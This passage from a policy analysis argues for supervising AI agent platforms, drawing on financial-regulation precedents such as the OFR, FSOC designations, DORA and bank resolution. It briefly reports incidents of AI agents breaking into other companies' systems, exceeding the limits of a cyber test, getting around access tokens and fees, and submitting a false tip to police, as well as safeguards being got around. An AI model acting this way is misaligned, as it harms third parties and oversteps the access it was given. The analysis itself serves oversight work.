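An isolated error should fall outside the draft. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the effects reach. If one hospital's agent misreads a decimal point and orders ten times too much of an expensive drug, the mistake may be costly, but its effects end at the hospital. Nobody knows this at first, though, because the same misreading could be about to happen at 200 other hospitals that use the same model. The supervisor would therefore need to look into some incidents that turn out to be outside its remit. If the agent instead ran a national payment link,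 the draft would cover its mistake, because many organisations share the link.

Gradual dependence on one model supplier is the hardest case. Over three years, the share of hospitals whose purchasing agents run on one company's model might rise from 20 to 70 percent without any failure. Under the draft, the supervisor would ask what would happen if the model stopped tomorrow. Even a 70 percent share might be tolerable if hospitals could switch to another model or order by telephone within the time limit, while 30 percent might be too much if they couldn't. A fixed cap on market share would be wrong for at least one of these situations.

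An AI model that keeps running but makes subtle mistakes is more dangerous than one that stops, because hospitals won't know they need to switch. An exercise would have to plant errors and record how long staff took to notice them. Hospitals left to themselves may prepare too little, and in Nagaraj and Lee's model, this shortfall grows the further the harm can spread. The result is theoretical, but it fits hospitals that each choose the best AI model for themselves and end up all depending on the same one.

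Such decisions would still require judgement under the draft. Two competent officials could disagree about whether an interruption is probable, but their dispute would be about insulin stocks and telephone lines, which is narrower than a dispute about the stability of society.

### Signs that the definition works

Governments could test a law's wording before passing it. They could give the same hundred past incidents to a team of lawyers and a team of engineers, and have each decide separately which ones the draft covers. Hacker and colleagues describe a "convergence problem", in which different disciplines can each identify systemic risk legitimately and still reach incompatible answers. If the two teams disagreed about a third of the incidents, the draft would have that problem too. If they agreed on nearly all of them, and the set included enough borderline incidents, the result would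 seriously weaken the sceptics' case.

Real outages would provide another test. If an exercise predicted that hospitals could manage for a day without a platform, but they ran short after three hours of a real outage, the exercise would have measured the wrong thing. After a few years, the supervisor's records would also show whether its mandate was too wide or too narrow. The mandate would be too wide if it covered most reported incidents, including minor ones, and too narrow if the supervisor had lacked the authority to act when a failure among agents cut off medicines in a whole region.

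If platforms began splitting into units that each served 99,000 people while running the same software, that would also show that the threshold was measuring corporate structure, and the legislature would have to count the units together.

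## Whether the supervisor could see the whole system

Under the draft mandate, the supervisor would have to know how many hospitals could run out of medicines if one model or platform failed. No company has that figure, and those who want it worked out disagree about how to do it. Some would rely on what regulators and companies share voluntarily, arguing that companies know which of their records matter and speak more freely to someone who can't compel them. Others want the supervisor to have a legal right to demand data and its own analysts to study it. They argue that companies share least when the facts are embarrassing, and that a record may look trivial until someone compares it with another company's.

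### A data office for the financial council

Before the 2008 crisis, no American authority could work out who owed what to whom across the financial system. Nobody had collected some of the necessary data. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that the law also stopped authorities from combining much of the data that did exist.

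The Dodd-Frank Act therefore created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) within the Treasury to supply FSOC and its members with data and analysis. The OFR can write rules that require financial companies to report data in a standard form, but it can't tell a bank how to behave. It can also subpoena a company's data after its director finds in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator. Its economists study risks such as hedge fund borrowing, and the office publishes regular monitors of several markets.

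Under confidentiality rules, FSOC's members can use the data but must protect them as securely as the OFR does, and they need the council's permission to pass them on. The public sees only anonymised, aggregated or masked results. Staff who have had access to confidential data cannot work for or advise a financial company for a year afterwards.

### Five years to see one market

The OFR's largest recent project concerned repos. In a repo, a borrower sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon at a slightly higher price, so the deal is in effect a short-term loan with the securities as collateral. Regulators could already see repos that passed through a clearing house or a bank acting for both sides, but not the individual deals that two firms negotiated privately, which make up most of hedge funds' repo business.

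The danger had been clear since 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed. It had repo deals with 75 firms, and many of them reportedly did not know its total exposure, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024).

FSOC asked for a permanent collection of repo data in 2016. The OFR began with centrally cleared repos and adopted a rule on them in February 2019. Repo interest rates jumped in September 2019 and again in March 2020, and both times regulators could not observe much of the activity.

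| Date | Step towards data on private repos |
|---|---|
| 2016 | FSOC calls for a permanent repo collection |
| September 2019 | Repo rates jump |
| 2022 | The OFR runs a pilot with nine dealers |
| January 2023 | It proposes a rule |
| 6 May 2024 | It adopts the rule |
| 2 December 2024 | Brokers and dealers start daily reports |
| 30 June 2025 | Other financial companies are due to start, three months later than planned |

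The rule came four years and eight months after the 2019 stress, and the first reports came almost seven months after that. Measured from FSOC's request, the delay was about eight years. The formal process, from proposal to first reports, took only 23 months. The OFR didn't propose anything until more than three years after the 2019 stress. Staff cuts may have contributed, since the first Trump administration had laid off 40 of the office's employees in August 2018, according to PYMNTS.

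The rule applies to firms with more than $10 billion in such borrowing and guarantees. The OFR expected about 40 brokers and dealers to report at first, and expected the data to cover over 90 percent of the market. The collection has since made more than $5 trillion of repo visible, on top of the $7 trillion regulators could already see, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The office had estimated the private market at $2.3 trillion in late 2021. Growth and different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, but anyone relying on the old estimate could have badly misjudged the market's size.

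Voluntary data were useful too. The nine dealers in the pilot took part by choice, and the OFR found a serious weakness from their records: in over 70 percent of private repos backed by US government bonds, the lender had taken no safety margin. But the records of nine dealers were not enough to work out how much one hedge fund had borrowed from all its lenders together.

It is too early to tell whether the compulsory data have improved any warning. A size threshold can also miss the source of a run. The money market fund that set off the run of September 2008 held $785 million of Lehman's debt, less than a tenth of the OFR's threshold. A supervisor of AI agents that questioned only the largest platforms could likewise overlook a small tool server that all of them use.

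Repo lenders at least had a record of every loan, and a loan means much the same thing at every bank, but agent platforms don't yet describe their dependencies in any common form. Agent products also change far too fast for a five-year wait. A law for agents would have to let the supervisor send new questions within weeks, without writing a separate rule each time.

### An early-warning office with a third of its staff

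The OFR rebuilt its staff after the 2018 cuts, from 111 in fiscal 2021 to 196 when Trump's second term began. By March 2026 it had about 100 and was preparing layoffs that would leave 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Its spending is due to fall from $100.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $62.0 million in fiscal 2027, although the office is funded by fees from large financial companies.

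Congressional Republicans call the office duplicative and say that FSOC can do its own research. But FSOC has only about 30 staff, so it could hardly take over the work without hiring. In 2025 Republicans tried to all but eliminate the office through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not be included. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs, defended the office in a public letter. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would set a minimum budget and staff for the office, according to congress.wiki.

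The office has kept its repo collection and its public monitors. In fiscal 2025 it updated 99 percent of the monitors and answered all of FSOC's research requests on time. But these figures mostly predate the latest layoffs, and they measure punctuality, not whether anyone spotted a risk. Employees told Government Executive that only a few people remained on the data team and that the administration had restricted what the office publishes. The OFR has also closed the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a platform where all FSOC members were meant to analyse data together. That would be the most serious loss for a supervisor of agents, whose whole purpose is to combine what separate regulators know.

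The cuts did not change the OFR's legal right to data. A legislature that gives a new supervisor the same right would still have to ensure that the supervisor has staff to review the data it receives.

### Requests in Europe, goodwill abroad

The ESRB usually gets firms' data indirectly. It asks the EU's financial authorities, central banks and national supervisors for aggregated figures that don't identify any firm. If it needs data on a particular firm, it can't ask the firm directly and must send the EU authorities a request explaining why that firm matters to the whole system. Derivatives are an exception, because a 2012 EU law gives the board access to the records of individual trades.

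This arrangement spares banks from reporting the same data twice, and it works well when somebody has already collected the right data. The FSB depends even more on other authorities. It has no legal power to demand anything, and its yearly survey of lending outside banks uses figures that national authorities volunteer. Those authorities can share these figures partly because they have already compelled their own banks and funds to report.

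No regulator has comparable data about AI agents. If hospitals have never had to list the platforms they use, a health department has no such list to share with a council, even if it wants to. The voluntary approach therefore needs either some mandatory reporting to individual regulators or unusually cooperative companies.

In the United States, the FTC can order companies in most industries to answer questions for a study, even if it suspects no wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. Such a study would be far too slow for responding to a faulty update, but it would be enough for a first map of who depends on whom. In Europe, the AI Office can demand information from a model's developer but has no such power over most platforms that rent a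 model.

### Facts that no single company holds

Four questions show what a view across companies would add:

| Question | Who holds the pieces |
|---|---|
| How many hospitals would be unable to order medicines if one model stopped? | The developer knows which platforms rent the model, each platform knows its customers, and each hospital knows its stocks |
| Which platforms rely on the same tool server? | Each platform knows its own suppliers; the server's operator may know only some of the users |
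| Is one fault causing trouble at several companies? | Each customer has its own complaint and each platform its own logs |
| Are two companies' agents driving up prices together? | Each platform has a record of one side; a marketplace may see both sides' trades but not the reasons for them |

Different kinds of organisation discovered the best-known incidents of 2026. Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect the break-in by OpenAI's agents, as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a cyber test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

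Anthropic found four more break-ins in its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four occurred during tests built by one outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. A supervisor would want to know whether the partner had built tests for other developers and made the same mistake there. Anthropic could ask the partner, but it had no right to see another customer's records.

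Public databases can't fill this gap. The OECD's incident monitor covers many companies, and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) summarises some of these break-ins. But the monitor draws on news reports, so it contains only what is already public. For finance, *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that each firm collect records of its agents' behaviour while the regulator's own agents watch sector-wide indicators for collusion or instability. This could help with the last two questions in the table if firms report the same indicators.

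### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips on unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there as though it might know something about a case.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. It published an account on 9 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had held the tip all along, but the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic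 and the police each had a separate record of the event, but for more than two months neither knew what had happened.

A law requiring companies to report an incident within a day of discovering it would have saved eight of the 81 days. To save more, the law would have had to make Anthropic search its records sooner, for example by requiring a weekly check of which forms its agents had submitted on real websites. A supervisor with access to the police records probably wouldn't have helped, because nobody would have had a reason to investigate one piece of spam.

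The rest of the report supports both sides of the dispute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House, and published cases that outsiders might never have found. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaving out the names is sensible in a public report, but it means other developers can't check whether their own agents have used the same flaw on the same site. A supervisor could take the names in confidence and ask every developer to check.

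One company's disclosure can also prompt another to check its own records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents of its own, according to Fortune (2026). The review missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR had no legal power over Anthropic, but preparing files for it exposed a gap in the company's own search.

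Published reports are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that never searches. If reporting were voluntary, the supervisor's list of incidents would partly reflect how candid each company was, and the most candid companies would have a reason to disclose less. Requiring all developers to search and report would remove that reason.

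### Secrets, targets and bills

Companies have good reasons to resist giving the supervisor a broad right to their data. An agent's logs may contain a patient's prescription, a bank's trading plans or a shop's negotiating limits. The OFR's confidentiality rules would help, but the supervisor should also ask for less data. To map dependencies, it needs to know which platform a hospital buys medicines through, but not what the hospital ordered or for whom.

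Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities could learn from data without copying them. In federated learning, each owner trains a model on its own computers and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These are less sensitive than raw records, though researchers have sometimes reconstructed training data from what such systems share. An authority's AI could also ask a company's AI how it would react to a shock, but the company's AI might behave differently in a crisis than its answers in a test suggested.

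Security is the harder problem, because an attacker who stole a map of dependencies would know which platform to hit to cut off the most hospitals. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A supervisor could limit the damage from a similar theft by keeping each sector's map on a separate system and combining them only for an exercise or an emergency.

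Costs depend mostly on how much detail the supervisor demands. After the Flash Crash of 2010, the SEC ordered stock exchanges to build a database of every order in American shares and options. The database was not complete until 2024, when it cost roughly $250 million a year to run, more than twice the OFR's budget. In 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting most customers' names and addresses to the database over privacy and security concerns. A complete record of what every agent does would be even larger, and most of it would never matter.

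A cheaper design would start with incident reports in a common format and a short register that each platform updates whenever it changes a model or major supplier. Detailed logs would stay with the company, which would have to preserve them and search them on request. Six months would be a reasonable minimum for keeping them. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 60 days, it might never have learned about the Philadelphia tip.

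Even good data may arrive too late, because supervisors often learn which facts mattered only after a crisis. This is a strong objection to trying to predict which fault will occur, but a weaker one to keeping a register of dependencies, since a list of the hospitals that depend on a platform is useful whatever makes the platform fail.

### A trial of compulsory data

The OFR's history suggests that a right to data and enough staff to use it are separate requirements, so a trial should vary them separately. Four teams could spend a year trying to warn of disruptions caused by agent platforms. Two would use only what companies and regulators volunteered. A temporary law would let the other two also demand the register, incident reports and searches of companies' logs. In each pair, one team would have five analysts and the other twenty.

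For each platform, each team would list in advance the organisations it expected a failure to disrupt. During an outage, it would record whom it warned and when. An independent referee would then compare the lists and warnings with what happened. Many of the cases would come from ordinary outages, but the referee could also add harmless faults, such as duplicate orders between test accounts on three platforms, to see which team first recognised them as one problem.

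Compulsory data would have proved useful if the teams that had them warned earlier and found more of the affected hospitals and shops, without raising many more false alarms. If both large teams did equally well, the money would be better spent on analysts. If the small team with compulsory data did no better than the small team without them, a right to demand data would be of little use to an office that could not afford enough analysts to study them.

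The companies would know about the trial, and some would volunteer more data than usual to show that compulsion was unnecessary. The teams using voluntary data would then do better than they could expect to once the threat of a permanent law had passed, so even a narrow win for the teams using compulsory data would be significant.

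## Who may bring a company under supervision

A supervisor with a register of dependencies would soon find platforms that many hospitals and banks rely on. Supporters of the register disagree about what the supervisor should be allowed to do next. Some would let it designate individual companies for stricter supervision. Others would let it address only risky activities, through rules for every company that engages in them.

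A rule on activities treats competitors alike. If every platform has to release updates in stages, no customer can save money by switching to a rival that skips this step. Designation is better suited to a risk that comes from one company's position. If most hospitals in a region order through the same platform, a rule written for all platforms will probably be too lax for that one or too strict for the smallest. A rule on activities also needs a regulator with authority over everyone involved, and agent platforms have no such regulator.

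### Four designations and a lawsuit

FSOC, the US council of financial regulators, can put a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. It must find that the company's distress, or its size, activities or connections, could threaten US financial stability. At least two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council, so the secretary alone can block a designation.

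The council took three years to use this power. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that by April 2013 it had still not designated any nonbank company, and that business groups had already warned it could face lawsuits. That July it designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. It then designated two insurers, Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife's final review alone took 17 months, and only the council's independent insurance expert voted against the designation.

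MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation. The council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it assumed the distress and asked what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It also predicted harm to other firms without estimating their losses, and it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. On cost, the judge relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an agency must consider cost before deciding that regulation is appropriate. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

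By then only Prudential was still designated. The council had released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company shed more than half of its assets, and AIG in September 2017. GE Capital's shrinking is the best evidence that designation can make a company less dangerous, although its parent had other reasons to leave finance. Prudential had grown since 2013, but the council decided that the company's failure would do less harm than previously thought, and released it in October 2018. The council has not designated a nonbank company since MetLife.

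### The same law under three sets of guidance

Congress left the power in place, but the council's policy on using it changed with the president. In December 2019, under Trump, the council voted unanimously for guidance that regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019) describes as a substantial transformation. The council would first try to address a risky activity through existing regulators. It would designate a company only if that failed and the benefits justified the costs, and it would assess how likely the company was to get into distress.

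The council under President Biden removed all of these conditions in November 2023. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) argues that waiting for other regulators kept the council from responding in time, and that financial crises are too unpredictable for a useful cost-benefit analysis. It also warns that an official estimate of a company's chance of failing could start a run on that company. The guidance kept other protections, including at least 60 days' notice before the council votes on whether to review a company in depth.

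Removing the conditions did not lead to any designations. CIGFO, a group of federal inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The inspectors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks and suggested changing the charter. The 2019 conditions therefore can't be the whole explanation for the lack of designations. The MetLife case had shown that a company could win in court, and the council did not have to justify itself to anyone if it left the power unused.

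In March 2026 the council proposed to bring the conditions back and add to them. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), a designation would go through these steps:

1. The council looks for risky activities across markets and asks existing regulators to deal with them. It can write to an agency and request a reply by a certain date.
2. If that does not work, the council makes a preliminary evaluation of a company.
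3. The company gets an "off-ramp": the council identifies what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat, and generally expects them to do it within 180 days.
4. If the threat remains, the council weighs costs against benefits, including how likely the company is to get into distress.
5. The council votes. To count as a threat, the danger must be sufficient to inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy, a higher bar than in 2023.

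The council could still take emergency action, but it concedes in its economic analysis that the new steps may delay the response to a threat that designation would address more effectively. In *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomes the off-ramp. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three advocacy groups oppose the whole proposal because it would make risky firms harder to designate.

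The proposal does not seem to be final. The council was still working on it in mid-July, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and the Treasury's account of the September meeting does not mention it. The 2023 guidance therefore appears to remain in force, but the council voted unanimously to replace it and is unlikely to use it.

An off-ramp would suit agent platforms well, because a platform can start staging its updates or keep an old version ready within weeks, so a 180-day deadline would be too long. An activities-first approach would suit them less well, because no existing regulator could act on the council's request. The 2019 guidance covered this problem in finance, giving a company outside the regulators' authority as an example of a rare case in which designation might be justified.

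FSOC could not fill this gap itself, because the law lets it designate only companies with at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets in finance. The council has shown interest in AI through its AI working group, whose work Treasury staff presented at the July meeting.

### Three powers over technology companies

The EU and UK have newer powers that cover technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime apply to suppliers that financial firms depend on. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

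| | DORA | UK critical third parties | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The three EU financial authorities, jointly | The Treasury, usually on the financial regulators' recommendation | A computing threshold creates a presumption; the Commission can add models or accept exceptions |
| What follows | Inspections, reports and recommendations from a lead overseer | Binding rules on resilience, testing and incident reports | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
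| How a company can contest it | A reasoned statement within six weeks, then the EU courts | Written representations, usually over three months, then judicial review | Arguments to the Commission, a request for reassessment after six months, and the EU courts |
| How many so far | 19 companies | 4 companies | No official list seems to be public |

Under DORA, the authorities start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then assess how important each supplier is and how easily its customers could replace it. They published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025, ten months after the law began to apply. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and SAP, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities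 publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The lead overseer's recommendations are not binding, but a supplier must follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend their use of the supplier.

At a meeting in Paris on 2 December, European officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

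Britain took longer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten stability, and in 2023 Parliament created the power to designate such companies. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for each designation, with no vote in Parliament. The regime came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury had still designated no one when an AWS outage disrupted many financial firms that October. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers. That July the Treasury designated the British or European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

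The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, believes the government may eventually need to consider specific AI firms too, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of companies. It should find candidates more easily from March 2027, when new rules will require financial firms to start reporting incidents and supplier arrangements.

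The AI Act instead uses a threshold that applies without anyone choosing a company. It presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and can argue that its model is an exception. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, whereas FSOC has designated four nonbank companies in 16 years.

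The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's guidance on agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer that disagrees can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

None of these powers fits the purchasing platform well. The AI Act would bring the developer of the platform's model under supervision, but not the platform itself. The financial regimes could cover the platform if enough banks depended on it, but the hospitals' dependence would not count. Britain's regulators may oversee only the services a company provides to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

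### A council, an agency or a threshold

A legislature could let a council or an agency designate agent platforms, or write a threshold into the law.

A threshold is much faster than designation by a council, since a platform comes under supervision as soon as it crosses the threshold. The European authorities took ten months to produce their first list, and FSOC took three years to designate its first two companies. But the comparison is a little unfair to councils, because FSOC's designation could have forced MetLife to hold more capital, while DORA and the British regime mainly require good risk management. All four companies designated in Britain publicly supported the regime's aims or promised to comply. If designation could force an agent platform to turn away customers, the platform would probably fight it as hard as MetLife did, whoever had made the decision.

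Fairness is harder to judge. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a concern that, under FSOC's early approach, a company that escaped designation could sell the same products as a designated rival without the extra costs. A threshold treats two platforms of the same size alike, even if only one has customers who could easily manage without it. An agency or a council can take that difference into account, but then has to defend its judgement in court. The MetLife ruling suggests that the law should state exactly what they must prove, for example whether they must show that a platform is likely to fail or only that its failure would do serious harm.

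Politics can weaken any method of deciding which companies to supervise. FSOC's chair is a member of the president's cabinet, and its guidance has repeatedly been reversed as administrations changed. In Britain, a government minister's department decides which companies to supervise. Legislators can also move a threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, had $209 billion at the end of 2022 and failed a few months later. The Federal Reserve could have applied the stricter standards to banks of that size but mostly chose not to. Still, Congress had to vote publicly to raise the threshold, while FSOC could stop designating companies without a vote.

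For agent platforms, the best arrangement is probably a threshold whose results an agency can correct. A platform that crossed the threshold would have two weeks to report itself, and its duties would begin soon afterwards unless the agency published a decision to exempt it. The agency could also supervise a company below the threshold, such as the operator of a small tool server that many large platforms use. Each company could ask for a new review every year and appeal to a court, but its duties would continue in the meantime unless the court suspended them.

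The agency might still never add a company. FSOC's designations committee could go almost five years without meeting because no one had to explain why it had not considered a company. The law could require the agency to publish a yearly list of the smaller services it had considered, with its reasons for not supervising any of them. FSOC had good reason not to publish such a list, since depositors or investors might pull their money from a company on it. Customers of a tool server have less reason to panic, though some might leave.

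A threshold based on the number of hospitals and other essential organisations served could have brought the purchasing platform under supervision long before its faulty update. The platform would already have had to release updates in stages and keep the old version ready. If nobody had designated it by that morning, even the six months the British Treasury allows would be far too long for a hospital without insulin.

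## Who may intervene when an agent platform fails

A designated company knows in advance that it is under supervision, but somebody also needs the authority to give it orders when its platform fails. Some people would give that authority to the supervisor, which knows the platform and can act within the hour. Others prefer the president or a minister, who answers to voters, receives intelligence about attacks and can direct several departments at once. A court offers the best protection against arbitrary or political orders, but a judge unfamiliar with the platform needs time to understand it.

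People also disagree about what an intervener should order. In proposals for AI emergencies, the usual assumption is that the safe course is to stop the system, whereas in bank and electricity law it is more often that the service must continue while someone else takes charge of it.

### Danger, breakdown and insolvency

The right course depends on what has gone wrong. If agents are breaking into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, stopping them is usually right even if customers suffer, because the agents can do more damage every hour they keep running.

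In a technical failure, part of the service still works, so the best remedy is often to restore the previous version and block only the faulty function. In an insolvency, the software may have no fault, but a cloud provider may cut off the platform for not paying its bill, and hospitals would lose a service that was working well. Somebody then has to pay the bill and find a new owner.

Officials may not know at first whether a bug or an attack is responsible, since either could cause repeated orders. Their first intervention should therefore do little harm if they have guessed wrong. For example, they could hold unusually large orders for an hour rather than shut the platform down completely.

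### How a bank can fail on Friday and open on Monday

Resolution is an orderly public takeover or winding-down of a failing company that keeps its essential services running. For an American bank, it works like this:

1. The state or federal authority that licensed the bank closes it, usually because it has almost no capital left or can't pay its depositors. The authority appoints the FDIC, the deposit insurer, as receiver.
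2. The FDIC takes control the same day. Shareholders lose their say, and senior managers usually lose their jobs.
3. If a buyer is ready, the FDIC sells it the deposits and loans. If not, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary company that it controls for two years, or up to five with extensions.
4. Cards, payments and branches keep working. The receiver can hold suppliers to most contracts, even if a contract lets them cancel when the bank fails.
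5. Shareholders bear losses first, followed by bondholders and other general creditors, and then depositors above the insured limit of $250,000. The insurance fund covers the rest.

Silicon Valley Bank went through these steps in March 2023, though not smoothly. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday 9 March, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning. The FDIC had no buyer, and it promised insured depositors their money by Monday. But more than 90 percent of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and many companies did not know how they would pay their staff. Signature Bank failed that Sunday, and the same evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used an exception for systemic risk to guarantee every deposit at both banks.

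A bridge bank opened on Monday with all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, so customers kept their money. First Citizens bought most of the business two weeks later. Shareholders lost their investment. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion, and later charged larger banks for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The takeover kept the service going, but the panic continued, and First Republic failed on 1 May.

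A bridge company for an agent platform would be harder to run than a bridge bank. The FDIC can honour a deposit with money from its fund, but a purchasing agent needs a rented model, a cloud account and engineers who understand the software. If the engineers leave or the model's developer ends the contract, the bridge company can't keep the agent running. Agent platforms also have no insurance fund.

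The failure of Bulb, a British energy company that supplied about 1.6 million homes, is a closer parallel. When Bulb ran out of money in November 2021, the energy regulator asked the High Court to appoint a special administrator. The government lent the administrator money to buy energy, and homes kept their supply until a rival, Octopus, took over the business a year later. A court could also appoint an administrator for an insolvent agent platform. There is usually some warning of insolvency, so a judge has time to consider the case before the money runs out.

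### Orders to keep the power on

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the US energy secretary can declare an electricity emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of fuel, and order a company to generate or deliver power. If the order conflicts with environmental rules, it expires within 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and the company is not liable for breaking those rules while it obeys. The company can ask the department to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court.

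During the Texas storm of February 2021, a federal emergency order let power plants exceed their pollution limits while people were losing heat. In May 2025, however, the energy secretary ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open eight days before it was due to close, and renewed the order repeatedly. The state's attorney general argued there was no emergency. An order that expires after 90 days can become close to permanent if the official who issued it also decides whether to renew it.

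Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can issue orders in response to attacks and solar storms only after the president declares a grid security emergency in writing. The orders last up to 15 days at a time. No president appears to have declared such an emergency.

A law for AI agents could borrow two features of these orders: protection from liability and compensation. A platform would need the protection because holding back orders on an official's instructions may break its contracts with hundreds of customers. The electricity act provides for compensation to a company that has to keep a plant running, and a nearly insolvent platform could not run for long without similar payments.

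### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States has already used a law written for exports to take an AI model offline in an emergency. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had stronger safeguards for general use, and Mythos went only to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

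The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

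The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique exposed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, every other model could write the same code, including the company's much weaker Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers.

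The legal basis was uncertain too. According to Just Security, Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has done so fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China. Its letter in this case cited a rule on foreign military intelligence and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either covers someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply, because the user never receives the model itself. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument, but the government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled.

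Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the letter, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

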